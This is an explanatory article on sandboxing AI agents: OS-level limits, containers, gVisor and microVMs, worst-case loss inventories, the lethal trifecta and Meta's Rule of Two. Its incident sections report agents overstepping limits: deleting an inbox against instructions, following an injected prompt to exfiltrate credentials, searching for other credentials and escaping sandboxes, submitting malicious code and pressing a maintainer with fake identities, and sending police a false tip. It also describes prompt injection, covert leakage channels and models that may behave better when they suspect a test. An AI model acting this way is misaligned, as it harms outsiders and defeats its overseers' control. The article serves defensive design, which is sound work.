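# Sandboxing AI agents: restricting compute, files and network on the assumption that the worst permitted action will be tried

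## What a sandbox for an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output takes effect as commands, file edits or network requests. People use agents to write and test software, sort email, fill in spreadsheets or search the web. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the agent's actions can reach. Software or hardware outside the agent's control enforces the limits. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes sandboxing as a boundary on what the agent can read, write and modify, and says this boundary makes failures easier to diagnose and undo, in addition to improving safety.

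A cautious designer assumes that the agent will eventually attempt the worst permitted action, the most damaging thing it can do within its sandbox's limits. The cause might be a mistake, a goal of the model's own or an attacker's instructions. Security engineers call everything that such an action could damage or disclose the blast radius, and a sandbox is mainly a way to reduce it.

### One action, from the model to the disk

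An agent works in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and roughly this happens:

1. The harness, an ordinary program that sits between the model and the tools, assembles a prompt from the user's request, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. It sends this text to the model.
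2. The model returns more text. Sometimes this is a final answer. In Bolin's example it is a request to run the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Nothing has happened on the computer yet: as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, explain, a model only proposes a tool call and cannot execute one.
3. The harness reads the request and starts a process, which is a running program with its own share of memory.
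4. The process cannot touch the disk directly. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls hardware, files, processes and network access. Each request of this kind is a system call: one to open the file, more to read it and print it. The kernel either carries out the call or returns an error.
5. The harness collects the output, adds it to the prompt and queries the model again.

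The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. Before then, a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin. The host is the computer on which the sandbox runs. For Codex, the host can be the user's own laptop, which holds their private files and passwords. In the other common arrangement, described by Xu and colleagues, OpenAI forwards the commands to an isolated container on its own servers.

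### Where a limit can hold

The first opportunity to block an action is at step 3, where the harness can refuse to run a command or pause and ask the user. But the harness receives only the text of the command, and a short command can start a long program that the agent wrote a minute earlier.

The kernel is better placed to enforce restrictions because every program has to go through it. Arch Linux's copy of the Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. O'Reilly's *Chapter 9. System Calls* lists security as one reason for this interface, since the kernel can check a request before satisfying it. A kernel rule that blocks access to a folder applies regardless of which program requests the folder or how the model phrased the command. A virtual machine adds another boundary beneath the kernel that the agent's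 programs use.

A sandbox can also limit outbound network traffic with a proxy, a program that relays network requests and can inspect, refuse or alter them. Xu and colleagues write that OpenAI's hosted containers send all outbound traffic through a proxy that allows only approved destinations. The container holds only placeholders for credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to another system who is making a request. The proxy replaces the placeholders with the real values when it sends requests to approved destinations.

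These limits cover only the actions that pass through them. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes applies to the built-in shell tool. Tools the user adds run outside it and need their own restrictions. An agent described as running in a sandbox may therefore still read its owner's email through a connector outside that sandbox.

The Codex harness also describes the sandbox in the prompt, listing the folders the agent may write to and advising it when to ask for permission. This description helps the model avoid pointless attempts, but the operating system enforces the limits and would refuse a forbidden write even if the description were deleted. Without the operating system's rule, the only safeguard would be the model's compliance. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, make the same distinction about OpenClaw, a popular open-source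 agent that runs on its user's own machine. Its instruction files are suggestions that text arriving later can override.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting her inbox, and messages from her phone did not stop it. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the inbox was so large that the software replaced the conversation with a shorter version, which left out her instruction. Fortune (2026) reported that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. If the agent had only had permission to read mail, it could not have deleted any, even after losing the instruction.

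Hostile text can also override an agent's instructions. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Databases can reliably block the equivalent attack, SQL injection, because they can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between them. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness.

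Training makes models much harder to fool, but attacks still have some probability of succeeding. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that "train the model to never do X" gives a guarantee that varies with the input and the context. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, on one benchmark of prompt injection. Attackers succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts. The higher figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads web pages all day, since an attacker can keep trying.

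### Three sources of harm, and one limit against them

Anthropic groups the risks by source. In user misuse, the person in charge directs the agent to do something harmful, either maliciously or carelessly, for example by asking for a destructive command they don't understand. In model misbehaviour, the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. External attackers work through the files, tools and web pages the agent uses, or attack the software around the agent directly.

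Each of these causes needs a different remedy: rules and training for users, better training for models, and filters for hostile text. A limit in the environment applies later, when the agent attempts the action, so it works the same way for all three. In Anthropic's example, a credential never enters the sandbox, so the agent cannot send it out, whether the attempt comes from a user, an unexpected line of problem-solving or an attacker.

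An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why a sandbox is useful. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs, though the exercise tested only one prompt, so the rate is weak evidence about other attacks. The failure is hard to classify because an attacker wrote the instruction, an innocent user gave it, and the model did as its user asked. Defences that compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes would have found no mismatch. Either a block on unapproved outbound connections or a file restriction that kept the credentials out of reach would have stopped the transfer, without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

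A sandbox restrains a careless or malicious user only if someone else controls its settings. It also does nothing to stop the agent from going wrong. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend their own harness, states that a hijacked model can still do damage within the permissions a human has granted it. For example, an agent allowed to write to customers can send them something terrible.

### Collateral damage and exfiltration

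A sandbox limits two main kinds of harm, whatever its source. Collateral damage is harm to files, systems or other people's work that the agent had no reason to touch for its task. Exfiltration is moving data out of the environment to someone who should not have it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two everyday cases, adapted from the company's incident log, in which no attacker was involved. In the first, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague. In the second, an agent prepared to post a script on a public code-sharing site to share it for debugging, although the script may have been confidential.

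A sandbox needs separate limits to stop an agent from destroying files and from leaking them. An agent that can read the whole disk and connect anywhere, but can't write, can publish every file without being able to destroy any. If it can write everywhere but has no network access, it can destroy files but not publish them. Leaks also can't be undone, whereas deleted files can be restored from a backup.

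### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists described the second harm long before there were AI agents. In the early 1970s many people shared one large computer, and a user might want to run somebody else's program on private data. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, calls the user's program the customer and the borrowed program the service. Even if the service can reach only the data the customer gives it, it may do its job badly or pass the data to the service's owner. Wrong results are evidence of a bad job, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it cannot leak the data.

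Lampson lists ways a program could leak a customer's data to the program's owner. Some are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open later. Some use a channel that has to exist, such as the bill the owner must receive, where the amount can encode a few bits of the data. Others use things that nobody designed for communication, which Lampson calls covert channels. For example, a program can vary how hard it works the machine, which affects the speed of other programs, and a second program can read a message from the changes.

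Lampson's rule of total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program, is enough to prevent all of this. He dismisses it as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He replaces it with a rule of transitivity, under which any program that the confined program calls must either be confined too or be trusted by the customer not to leak. For an agent, this extends the problem beyond the sandbox to the proxy that relays its requests and the server that supplies its software packages. Where blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, Lampson suggests limiting how many bits it can carry. He also doubts that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

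Two years later, in 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, two of which underlie most sandboxes. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argue that this limits the damage an accident or error can do, which is now called the blast radius. Fail-safe defaults, an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. If the designer forgets to permit something the program needs, the program fails and somebody notices, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden things may go unnoticed for years because the program still works. Network engineers now call this rule default deny, and the list of exceptions an allowlist.

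Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A secure system aims to prevent all unauthorised use. To prove that it succeeds, one would have to show that the designer had anticipated every possible threat.

### When the confined program chooses its own actions

Lampson's service was a fixed program. It might be malicious, but in principle someone could read it. An agent composes new commands as it runs, which changes the problem in several ways.

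An agent responds differently from an ordinary program when a sandbox refuses an action. An ordinary program that gets an unexpected error usually stops, or does whatever its author wrote for that case. When an agent gets one, the error message goes into the next prompt, and the model may propose another route. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Anthropic has also seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task, and it observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions. It is therefore unsafe to assume that an agent will miss a gap in the sandbox just because a fixed program would never find it.

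An agent can also choose what to leak. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, returns to Lampson's advice to limit the capacity of a channel that one cannot close. Suppose such a channel carries one bit an hour. A 256-bit secret key then takes more than ten days to leak, which may be slow enough. But a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a particular patient has a particular diagnosis, takes one hour. A fixed program is no more likely to leak that fact than any other part of the patient's record, whereas a capable agent could select it. A limit on leakage therefore limits harm only if the sender does not choose strategically, or the sender and receiver have no shared idea of which fact matters, or the channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains. The argument is theoretical and needs a recipient who can read the signal, and for most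 agents an open internet connection is a much larger hole than a faint covert channel. Still, the argument undermines the assumption that a small leak does little harm.

Least privilege also becomes harder to apply, because the necessary privileges depend on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a software project, saying that the work is done. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and by now the agent has read text that a stranger may have written. They consider working out permissions safely from a plain-language request an open research problem. *Sandlock* (2026), a system for confining agents' code on Linux, addresses a related problem. The operator has to fix a static policy before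 the agent decides what to run, but the safe policy often depends on facts that emerge only during the run.

Operators tend to set one boundary wide enough for the whole task, which allows more access than any single step requires. If the sandbox held a fixed program, they could read its code to see how much of that extra access it would ever use. An agent's actions aren't spelled out in code beforehand, so operators have to work out the worst that the boundary allows.

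## Listing the worst things the agent is allowed to do

The designer first lists every action the agent can take that nothing outside the model blocks. Deletion stays on the list even if the agent has been told not to delete files, because the agent may do it anyway, as Summer Yue found when an agent deleted emails from her inbox. The designer then looks for actions that do more damage together than separately, estimates the loss from each combination, and removes permissions until the owner can accept the largest remaining loss.

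### Making the inventory

Five headings cover most of the list:

- what the agent can read, including mailboxes, databases, saved passwords and anything that other people can post where the agent will see it
- what it can write, change or delete
- what it can run, and with whose privileges
- whom it can contact, which covers websites, email addresses and other computers on the same network
- what it can spend, in money, computing time or paid calls to a model

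It is easy to overlook some of what an agent can read. After the phishing exercise of February 2026, in which Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials, staff at Anthropic posted the working prompt in an internal Slack channel to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the thread so that staff would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

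Suppose a small online shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails. The agent can read the support inbox and a database of 40,000 customers. It can send email to any address, delete messages, and issue refunds of up to £200 each. It can also edit a folder of report scripts, because it was once asked to fix a typo there. None of these permissions looks alarming by itself.

The trouble appears when the designer combines the entries. If the agent can read a secret and reach a destination, it can leak the secret there, so this agent could email the whole customer list to a stranger. If the agent can write a file that a program later runs, it can control whatever that program controls. If the shop's server runs the report scripts every night with full privileges, an agent that can edit those scripts can make the server do anything, hours after its own session has ended. Repeating a single entry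 can also cause serious harm. A £200 refund is a small loss, but 500 of them cost £100,000.

With invented figures, the shop's list might look like this:

| Worst permitted action | What makes it possible | Loss | Can the shop undo it? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the server, including the customer database | Editable scripts that a nightly job runs | £600,000 | Partly | Make the script folder read-only |
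| Email the customer list to a stranger | Whole database readable, any address reachable | £400,000 | No | Show only the orders of the customer who wrote, and allow replies only to that customer |
| Issue hundreds of refunds | No limit on their number | £100,000 | Partly | Cap refunds at £500 a day |
| Delete the support inbox | Permission to delete mail | £5,000 | Yes, if a separate backup exists | Remove the permission |
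| Send false or abusive replies | Permission to reply | £3,000 | No | None, because the job requires it |

The database, the mail server and the payment system would have to enforce these changes.

### Estimating losses and removing permissions

The estimates can be rough, as long as they distinguish a £5,000 loss from a £500,000 one, so that the designer knows where to start. Precision matters less than counting the loss that remains after recovery, and including only recovery that the agent cannot prevent. A backup that the agent can delete should not be included.

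Recovery also depends on how soon somebody notices the damage. The £500 daily cap on refunds limits the loss to £500 if the owner checks the account every day, but to £3,500 if she checks once a week. Leaks and messages to other people are hard to undo even if someone notices them quickly.

The designer works down from the largest loss. When a loss depends on a combination of permissions, removing any one of them prevents it, so the designer removes the one the job needs least. The shop's agent has to read email and send replies, but it doesn't need to edit scripts. Making the scripts folder read-only removes the £600,000 loss and barely affects the agent's work. The customer list then becomes the worst item. Once the shop has made all the changes, the largest remaining loss is the £3,500 in refunds. If the owner decided beforehand that she could bear a £5,000 loss, she can stop there.

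### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A list of 20 entries contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Few designers will check them all, but they can use two shortcuts to find combinations that are usually dangerous.

In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to a combination of three abilities: reading private data, taking in content that an untrusted person could have written, and communicating with the outside world. If an agent has all three, a prompt injection in the untrusted content can make it collect the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the abilities blocks this attack.

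Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, builds on Willison's idea. Under the rule, an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. A person or some other reliable check should approve the actions of an agent that needs all three. Unlike Willison's version, Meta's counts the ability to change things, so it also covers an attacker who wants to destroy data rather than steal it.

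Both tests are quick, and the shop's agent fails them because any customer can write to it. But they don't measure how much could be lost. After the shop's changes, the agent still fails both tests because it reads untrusted email, sees private data and sends messages. Yet the most it can now disclose is a customer's own order to that customer.

The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two also pass some agents that can do serious harm. The lethal trifecta concerns theft, so it does not cover deletion. The Rule of Two allows an agent to tidy a company's main database unsupervised as long as it reads nothing untrustworthy, even though the agent could delete the wrong table by mistake. An agent with no private data and no way to send data out passes both tests even if it can run up a huge computing bill in an endless loop. Willison has also objected that untrusted input combined with the power to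 change things can do harm even without private data. Both tests are useful for a first look at a design, but the full list is still necessary.

### Why the largest loss matters more than the average

The worst-case criterion can be put formally. Let *A* be the set of actions that a design permits, including sequences of actions, and let *L(a)* be the loss from action *a* after recovery. The score of the design is

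*W* = the maximum of *L(a)* over all *a* in *A*

and the owner accepts the design only if *W* is no greater than a limit fixed in advance. The more familiar measure is expected loss, which is the sum of *p(a)* × *L(a)*, where *p(a)* is the probability that the agent takes action *a*.

Expected loss per attempt can make a bad design look tolerable. Suppose each hostile email has a 0.1% chance of making the shop's agent leak the customer list, the same single-attempt rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark. If a leak would cost £400,000, the expected loss is £400 per email, the same as two refunds. But the shop will receive more than one such email. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance per attempt. For 1,000 attempts at 0.1%, that is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With a model ten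 times harder to fool, the chance is about 10% after 1,000 attempts and about 63% after 10,000.

Expected loss also comes out large if the shop counts all the emails. The arithmetic therefore rules out judging an agent by a single attempt, but it doesn't by itself rule out using probabilities. The better argument for using the maximum loss is that nobody knows *p* well enough to rely on it.

Anthropic's figures show how much *p* can vary. If attempts on Opus 4.7 had been independent, each with a 0.1% chance of success, at least one in 100 would have succeeded about 9.5% of the time. The measured figure, with attackers who could adapt, was 5 to 6%. One plausible reason is that attacks never succeed in some test cases and succeed early in others. If so, the 63% is too high for an attacker who keeps trying against a strong case. But an attacker who finds a weak case can succeed far more often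 than the average, as with the prompt in the phishing exercise, which worked in 24 of 25 runs.

The model's defences detected nothing anomalous in that exercise because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. A designer who had listed the agent's permitted actions could have found the danger without seeing the prompt. The list would have shown, before anyone wrote the email, that the agent could read the credentials file and reach the outside address.

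### A permitted action that harmed nobody's sandbox

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned that its own list of the worst things an agent could do had been too short. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in which agents had to solve a challenge, such as finding protected data, on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. AISI gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking.

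In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

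Outsiders were exposed even though no agent broke out of its sandbox, because the network settings permitted the connections these actions used. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's property, but a list of possible losses also has to include other people's property. Checking for the lethal trifecta would probably not have flagged this design either, since the agents didn't need AISI's private data to attack an outside project.

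AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it concedes that several cases came close and that human vigilance rather than a technical barrier prevented harm. It says it had allowed internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Open internet access had always permitted an attack on a stranger's project, but the chance that an agent would carry one out had grown. A design that depends on that chance being low needs a new estimate of it for every new model.

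The agents had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone, but one might not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. They started from a summary of the agent's work just before it submitted the malicious code, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. When it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 pieces added. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

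These replays begin at a point where the model was already about to attack, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary work. They do show that a model's answers about its limits can be a poor guide to what it will do. The instruction helped a great deal, but it still failed 3 times in 25, so the action has to stay on the list.

Newer models have taken fewer harmful actions in replayed incidents. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* gives Anthropic's results from replays of incident scenarios, in which severely harmful actions fell from 82% to between 31 and 33% with Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In the AISI replays, Järviniemi and colleagues recorded no attacks by the later Claude Opus 5.5. They think the improvement may come partly from that model's greater awareness that it might be in a test. If so, it could behave worse outside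 tests, which is another reason not to base a design on a measured rate.

AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is building finer network controls into its simulated networks. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected."

### When the list of forbidden actions has a gap

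Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that its owner offered only for a fee or to holders of an access token, and got around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and much less severe than that of the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier that year.

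The web form is the most useful case for a designer. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it was given a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented tip. The instructions, according to Anthropic's account quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but left it free to submit other forms.

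Whoever wrote those instructions had thought about harm with some care but still left a gap. As Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975, a list of forbidden things fails silently when its author forgets one. An inventory of what the browser could do would have included "send text to any website that accepts it", which would have made a false report to the police easy to foresee. The police never passed the tip on for investigation because it had been marked as spam, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

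Anthropic responded in October by suspending live web access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the suspension will last until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company had already changed its default setup for tests of hacking ability in August, after the AISI incident and three others in which Claude models had reached real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) specifies a hardened sandbox with no internet access and a single outside connection, to the model itself.

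### Whether worst-case design makes agents useless

Critics of worst-case design can argue that because every useful agent can do some harm, removing every risky permission would leave an agent that can't do its job. Anthropic's chat product provides evidence for this. Claude runs code there in a temporary container on the company's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Anthropic says that the potential damage is minimal, but that what Claude can do there is equally limited. Similarly, AISI left internet access open in its test because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could achieve, and a sealed test may understate that.

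But the criterion limits the loss, which can be done while leaving the agent a great deal of freedom. An agent that works on a copy of a project can rewrite or delete every file in it. If the copy holds no secrets and the agent can't contact anyone, the worst outcome is a ruined copy and some wasted computing time. The shop's agent answers just as many emails after the changes as before. Narrow permissions can even allow an agent to be used in more places. Anthropic gives the example of read-only access to a database, which a company can grant far more widely than permission to change live data.

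Firm limits also replace some supervision. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, requests for the user's permission fell by 84%. The sandbox let the agent write only to its workspace, the folder it is meant to work in, and blocked network access by default. The 84% figure doesn't measure work done or harm avoided, but an agent that can run for an hour without asking is more useful than one that stops every minute, and the limits make it acceptable to let the agent run that long.

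The objection is much stronger for jobs that can't be done without dangerous access. An agent that repairs a live service needs access that would also let it break the service. Anthropic now routinely gives agents enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have immediately refused to do a year earlier. It says it changed its practice because failures have become less likely and it would now lose more benefits by not using the agents. It could not have reached that decision by considering only the maximum loss.

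An owner who thinks an unlikely loss is worth risking can raise the limit on the worst case, but she then has to state how much she is prepared to lose, however small the probability. Probability is still useful for choosing between designs that stay within the limit, since losing £3,000 every week is worse than losing it once in ten years. The designer also has to stop tracing consequences somewhere. Any agent that can write to a person could in theory cause a disaster through what that person does next, so counting every imaginable chain of events would rule out all such agents. Careful designers may disagree about how many steps to follow.

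If a job's possible loss exceeds the limit, the owner can often divide the job between two agents. One reads untrusted messages and fills in a fixed form, and the other acts on the form without seeing the messages. The owner can also require a person to approve the single action that could cause the large loss. If neither measure reduces the possible loss enough, the remaining choice is not to deploy the agent. Anthropic made that choice with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it considered the model's blast radius too high for release.

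## Separating the agent's code from the host and limiting its computing power

Once the designer has decided which permissions to remove, a boundary has to enforce that decision on the programs the agent writes. For example, a script that tries to change a payroll file outside the workspace has to make a system call to open it. Four main kinds of boundary can handle that call, and they differ in which kernel receives it and how much other software has to work correctly. Correctness matters because a script can also send a malformed call that triggers a flaw in the code handling it.

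### Rules attached to a process

The lightest boundary leaves the script on the host's own kernel and attaches rules to its process. Sandboxes on Linux usually combine several mechanisms:

- Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system, such as the file tree, the network or the list of running programs. Bubblewrap, a small program that starts other programs in restricted conditions, relies on them. If the payroll file isn't in the script's view, the kernel answers that no such file exists.
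- Landlock attaches a list of permitted folders and network ports to a process. The kernel checks the list before opening the payroll file and refuses permission.
- Seccomp filters system calls by type. It can block calls the script has no use for, which also puts the kernel code behind those calls out of reach.

On macOS, Seatbelt does a similar job by having the kernel enforce a written policy on each process.

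*Sandlock* combines these mechanisms. It copies its own process, and the copy applies the Landlock rules and the seccomp filter to itself. The copy loads the agent's code only once the original process is ready to supervise it, so none of that code runs without limits. The kernel enforces every rule that the operator could write in advance. Some decisions depend on details of the call, such as the address the agent's code wants to connect to. For these, seccomp pauses the code and passes the call to the supervisor, which copies the address, checks its copy and makes the connection itself. If the supervisor only approved the original call, another part of the agent's code could change the address between the check and the connection.

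The script can't remove such limits later. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes another Landlock-based sandbox, nono, whose restrictions last for the life of the process.

All of this depends on the host's kernel having no exploitable flaws. If a permitted system call triggers a serious flaw, the script may gain control of the whole machine. *Sandlock* treats the kernel and its own supervisor as trusted and excludes kernel vulnerabilities from its threat model.

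Process rules slow an agent down very little. In tests published in May 2026, Sandlock added about 5 ms to the start of a command, and a database ran as fast inside it as outside. The whole start took about 6 ms, 44 times faster than Docker, the most widely used container software, on the same workstation. If an agent runs 200 commands, each in a new sandbox, starting them takes 1.2 seconds with Sandlock and about 53 seconds with Docker. Process rules therefore suit an agent that works on a developer's own machine, uses the developer's tools and runs many short commands. They stop mistakes and most injected instructions, but not a script with a working kernel exploit.

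### Containers

A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have a restricted view of the machine. It normally comes with an image, a packaged file tree that holds the programs and libraries the processes need. The script's call still goes to the host's kernel, which looks for the payroll file in the container's file tree and doesn't find it. Isolation therefore still depends on the kernel having no exploitable flaws, and also on the setup software not giving the container extra privileges.

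An agent can also crash a shared kernel without escaping its sandbox. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains its models in sandboxes, with more than 380,000 running at once. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that one agent, while searching every file from the top of the file tree, read a kernel status file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. In a hacking exercise, another agent mistakenly ran its attack inside its own container and crashed that kernel too. Such a crash stops every container on the same kernel, so one careless agent can destroy the work of many others. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which separate them from the physical machine's kernel.

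Most of the time a container takes to start can go on fetching its image. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, timed a container with three large Python packages on a machine that had no stored copy of the image. It was ready after 17.4 seconds, of which downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages took 15.0. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a running sandbox with one of the packages already in memory, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. From 50 such snapshots they fitted a simple rule:

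restore time in seconds = 0.32 + 0.0031 × size in megabytes

A 100 MB snapshot should therefore take about 0.63 seconds. But the operator can't always put everything into the snapshot beforehand. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions studied, the agent imported new packages after its first step.

DeepSeek shortens the wait by fetching parts of an image only when a program reads them. In a test with 8,192 containers, all the tasks finished in about 35 minutes, compared with more than 60 when each machine downloaded whole images first.

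Containers are a reasonable choice for ordinary software work that needs many Linux packages, as long as the machine holds nothing valuable or the containers run inside a virtual machine.

### A kernel that runs as an ordinary program

Google's gVisor puts a second, simplified kernel between the script and the host. According to a Docker blog post, a component called the Sentry intercepts every system call the script makes and handles it with its own versions of Linux's file, network and memory functions. When the script tries to open the payroll file, the Sentry looks in the container's file tree and returns an error. For a permitted file, the Sentry may have to make a restricted, filtered call to the host to read the disk. A companion program, the Gofer, passes on such requests for files.

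The Sentry now has to be free of exploitable flaws. A script that takes control of it is still restricted by the filter on the Sentry's own system calls, so it usually needs another flaw to reach the rest of the host. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) nevertheless rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than running containers inside virtual machines, because the host's kernel still handles some of the calls.

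How much gVisor slows an agent's programs depends on what they do. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents deployed in healthcare, reports a delay of 2 to 5 ms for each new network connection and a slowdown of 20 to 40% for reading files in sequence. The model took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond, so users would hardly notice the network delay. A large software build would slow down more because it reads thousands of files. gVisor also lacks some Linux behaviour that build tools rely on.

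A sandboxed program can also slow down when other programs on the same host use a lot of memory. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found that programs under gVisor started from a slower baseline, because gVisor translates memory addresses twice, and slowed further as their neighbours used more memory. Virtual machines running on Firecracker, Amazon's software for small virtual machines, didn't slow down in this way after their initial start.

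gVisor suits a service that runs code for many strangers on shared servers, especially where the code does little work on disk.

### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A microVM is a small one that starts quickly because it leaves out most of the simulated hardware. The script's call goes to the virtual machine's kernel, called the guest kernel, which looks for the payroll file on a virtual disk that doesn't contain it. The host's kernel never receives the call. When the guest kernel needs something from outside, such as data from its disk, it sends a request to a virtual device. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, then fetches the data with a few system calls of its own.

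A script that exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control of only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the monitor, a virtual device, the processor or the hypervisor, the software that uses the processor's virtualisation features to keep each machine's memory separate. Prasakis (2026) bases the case for microVMs in *SideKernel* on this architecture, accepting that containers are weaker but leaving open how Seatbelt compares, because that depends on which attacks one expects. Any folder that the operator mounts from the host remains exposed in all these designs.

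A microVM can start in a fraction of a second. Pillar Security's *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code Now What* puts startup at roughly 150 ms for E2B, which uses Firecracker microVMs, and roughly 90 ms for Daytona, which uses containers.

Memory is usually the larger overhead. One DeepSeek server has stably run at least 3,200 containers or at least 800 microVMs. The four-to-one ratio is only a guide, because the workloads differ and neither figure is a measured maximum. MicroVMs waste some memory because the host and each guest keep separate copies of the same data from disk, and because guests hold on to memory they have stopped using. In DeepSeek's test, letting microVMs share one copy of the data cut the server's peak memory use by 40.2%.

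Better memory management can eliminate most of the memory that the host sets aside beyond what the guest is using. *ParaCell* (2026) measured this excess while Claude Code worked on software repairs. It averaged 15.9% with an existing method, HyperAlloc, and 0.4% with ParaCell's own design.

Isolation also hides the agent's activity from a company's security software. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, to large companies, their security teams found that their monitoring tools couldn't detect what the agent did inside its virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

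MicroVMs are the better choice when the designer expects hostile code, when customers who don't trust each other share a server, or when the agent needs administrator rights. Full virtual machines use more resources but can run Android or programs that need a graphical desktop.

### Five sandboxes measured on one server

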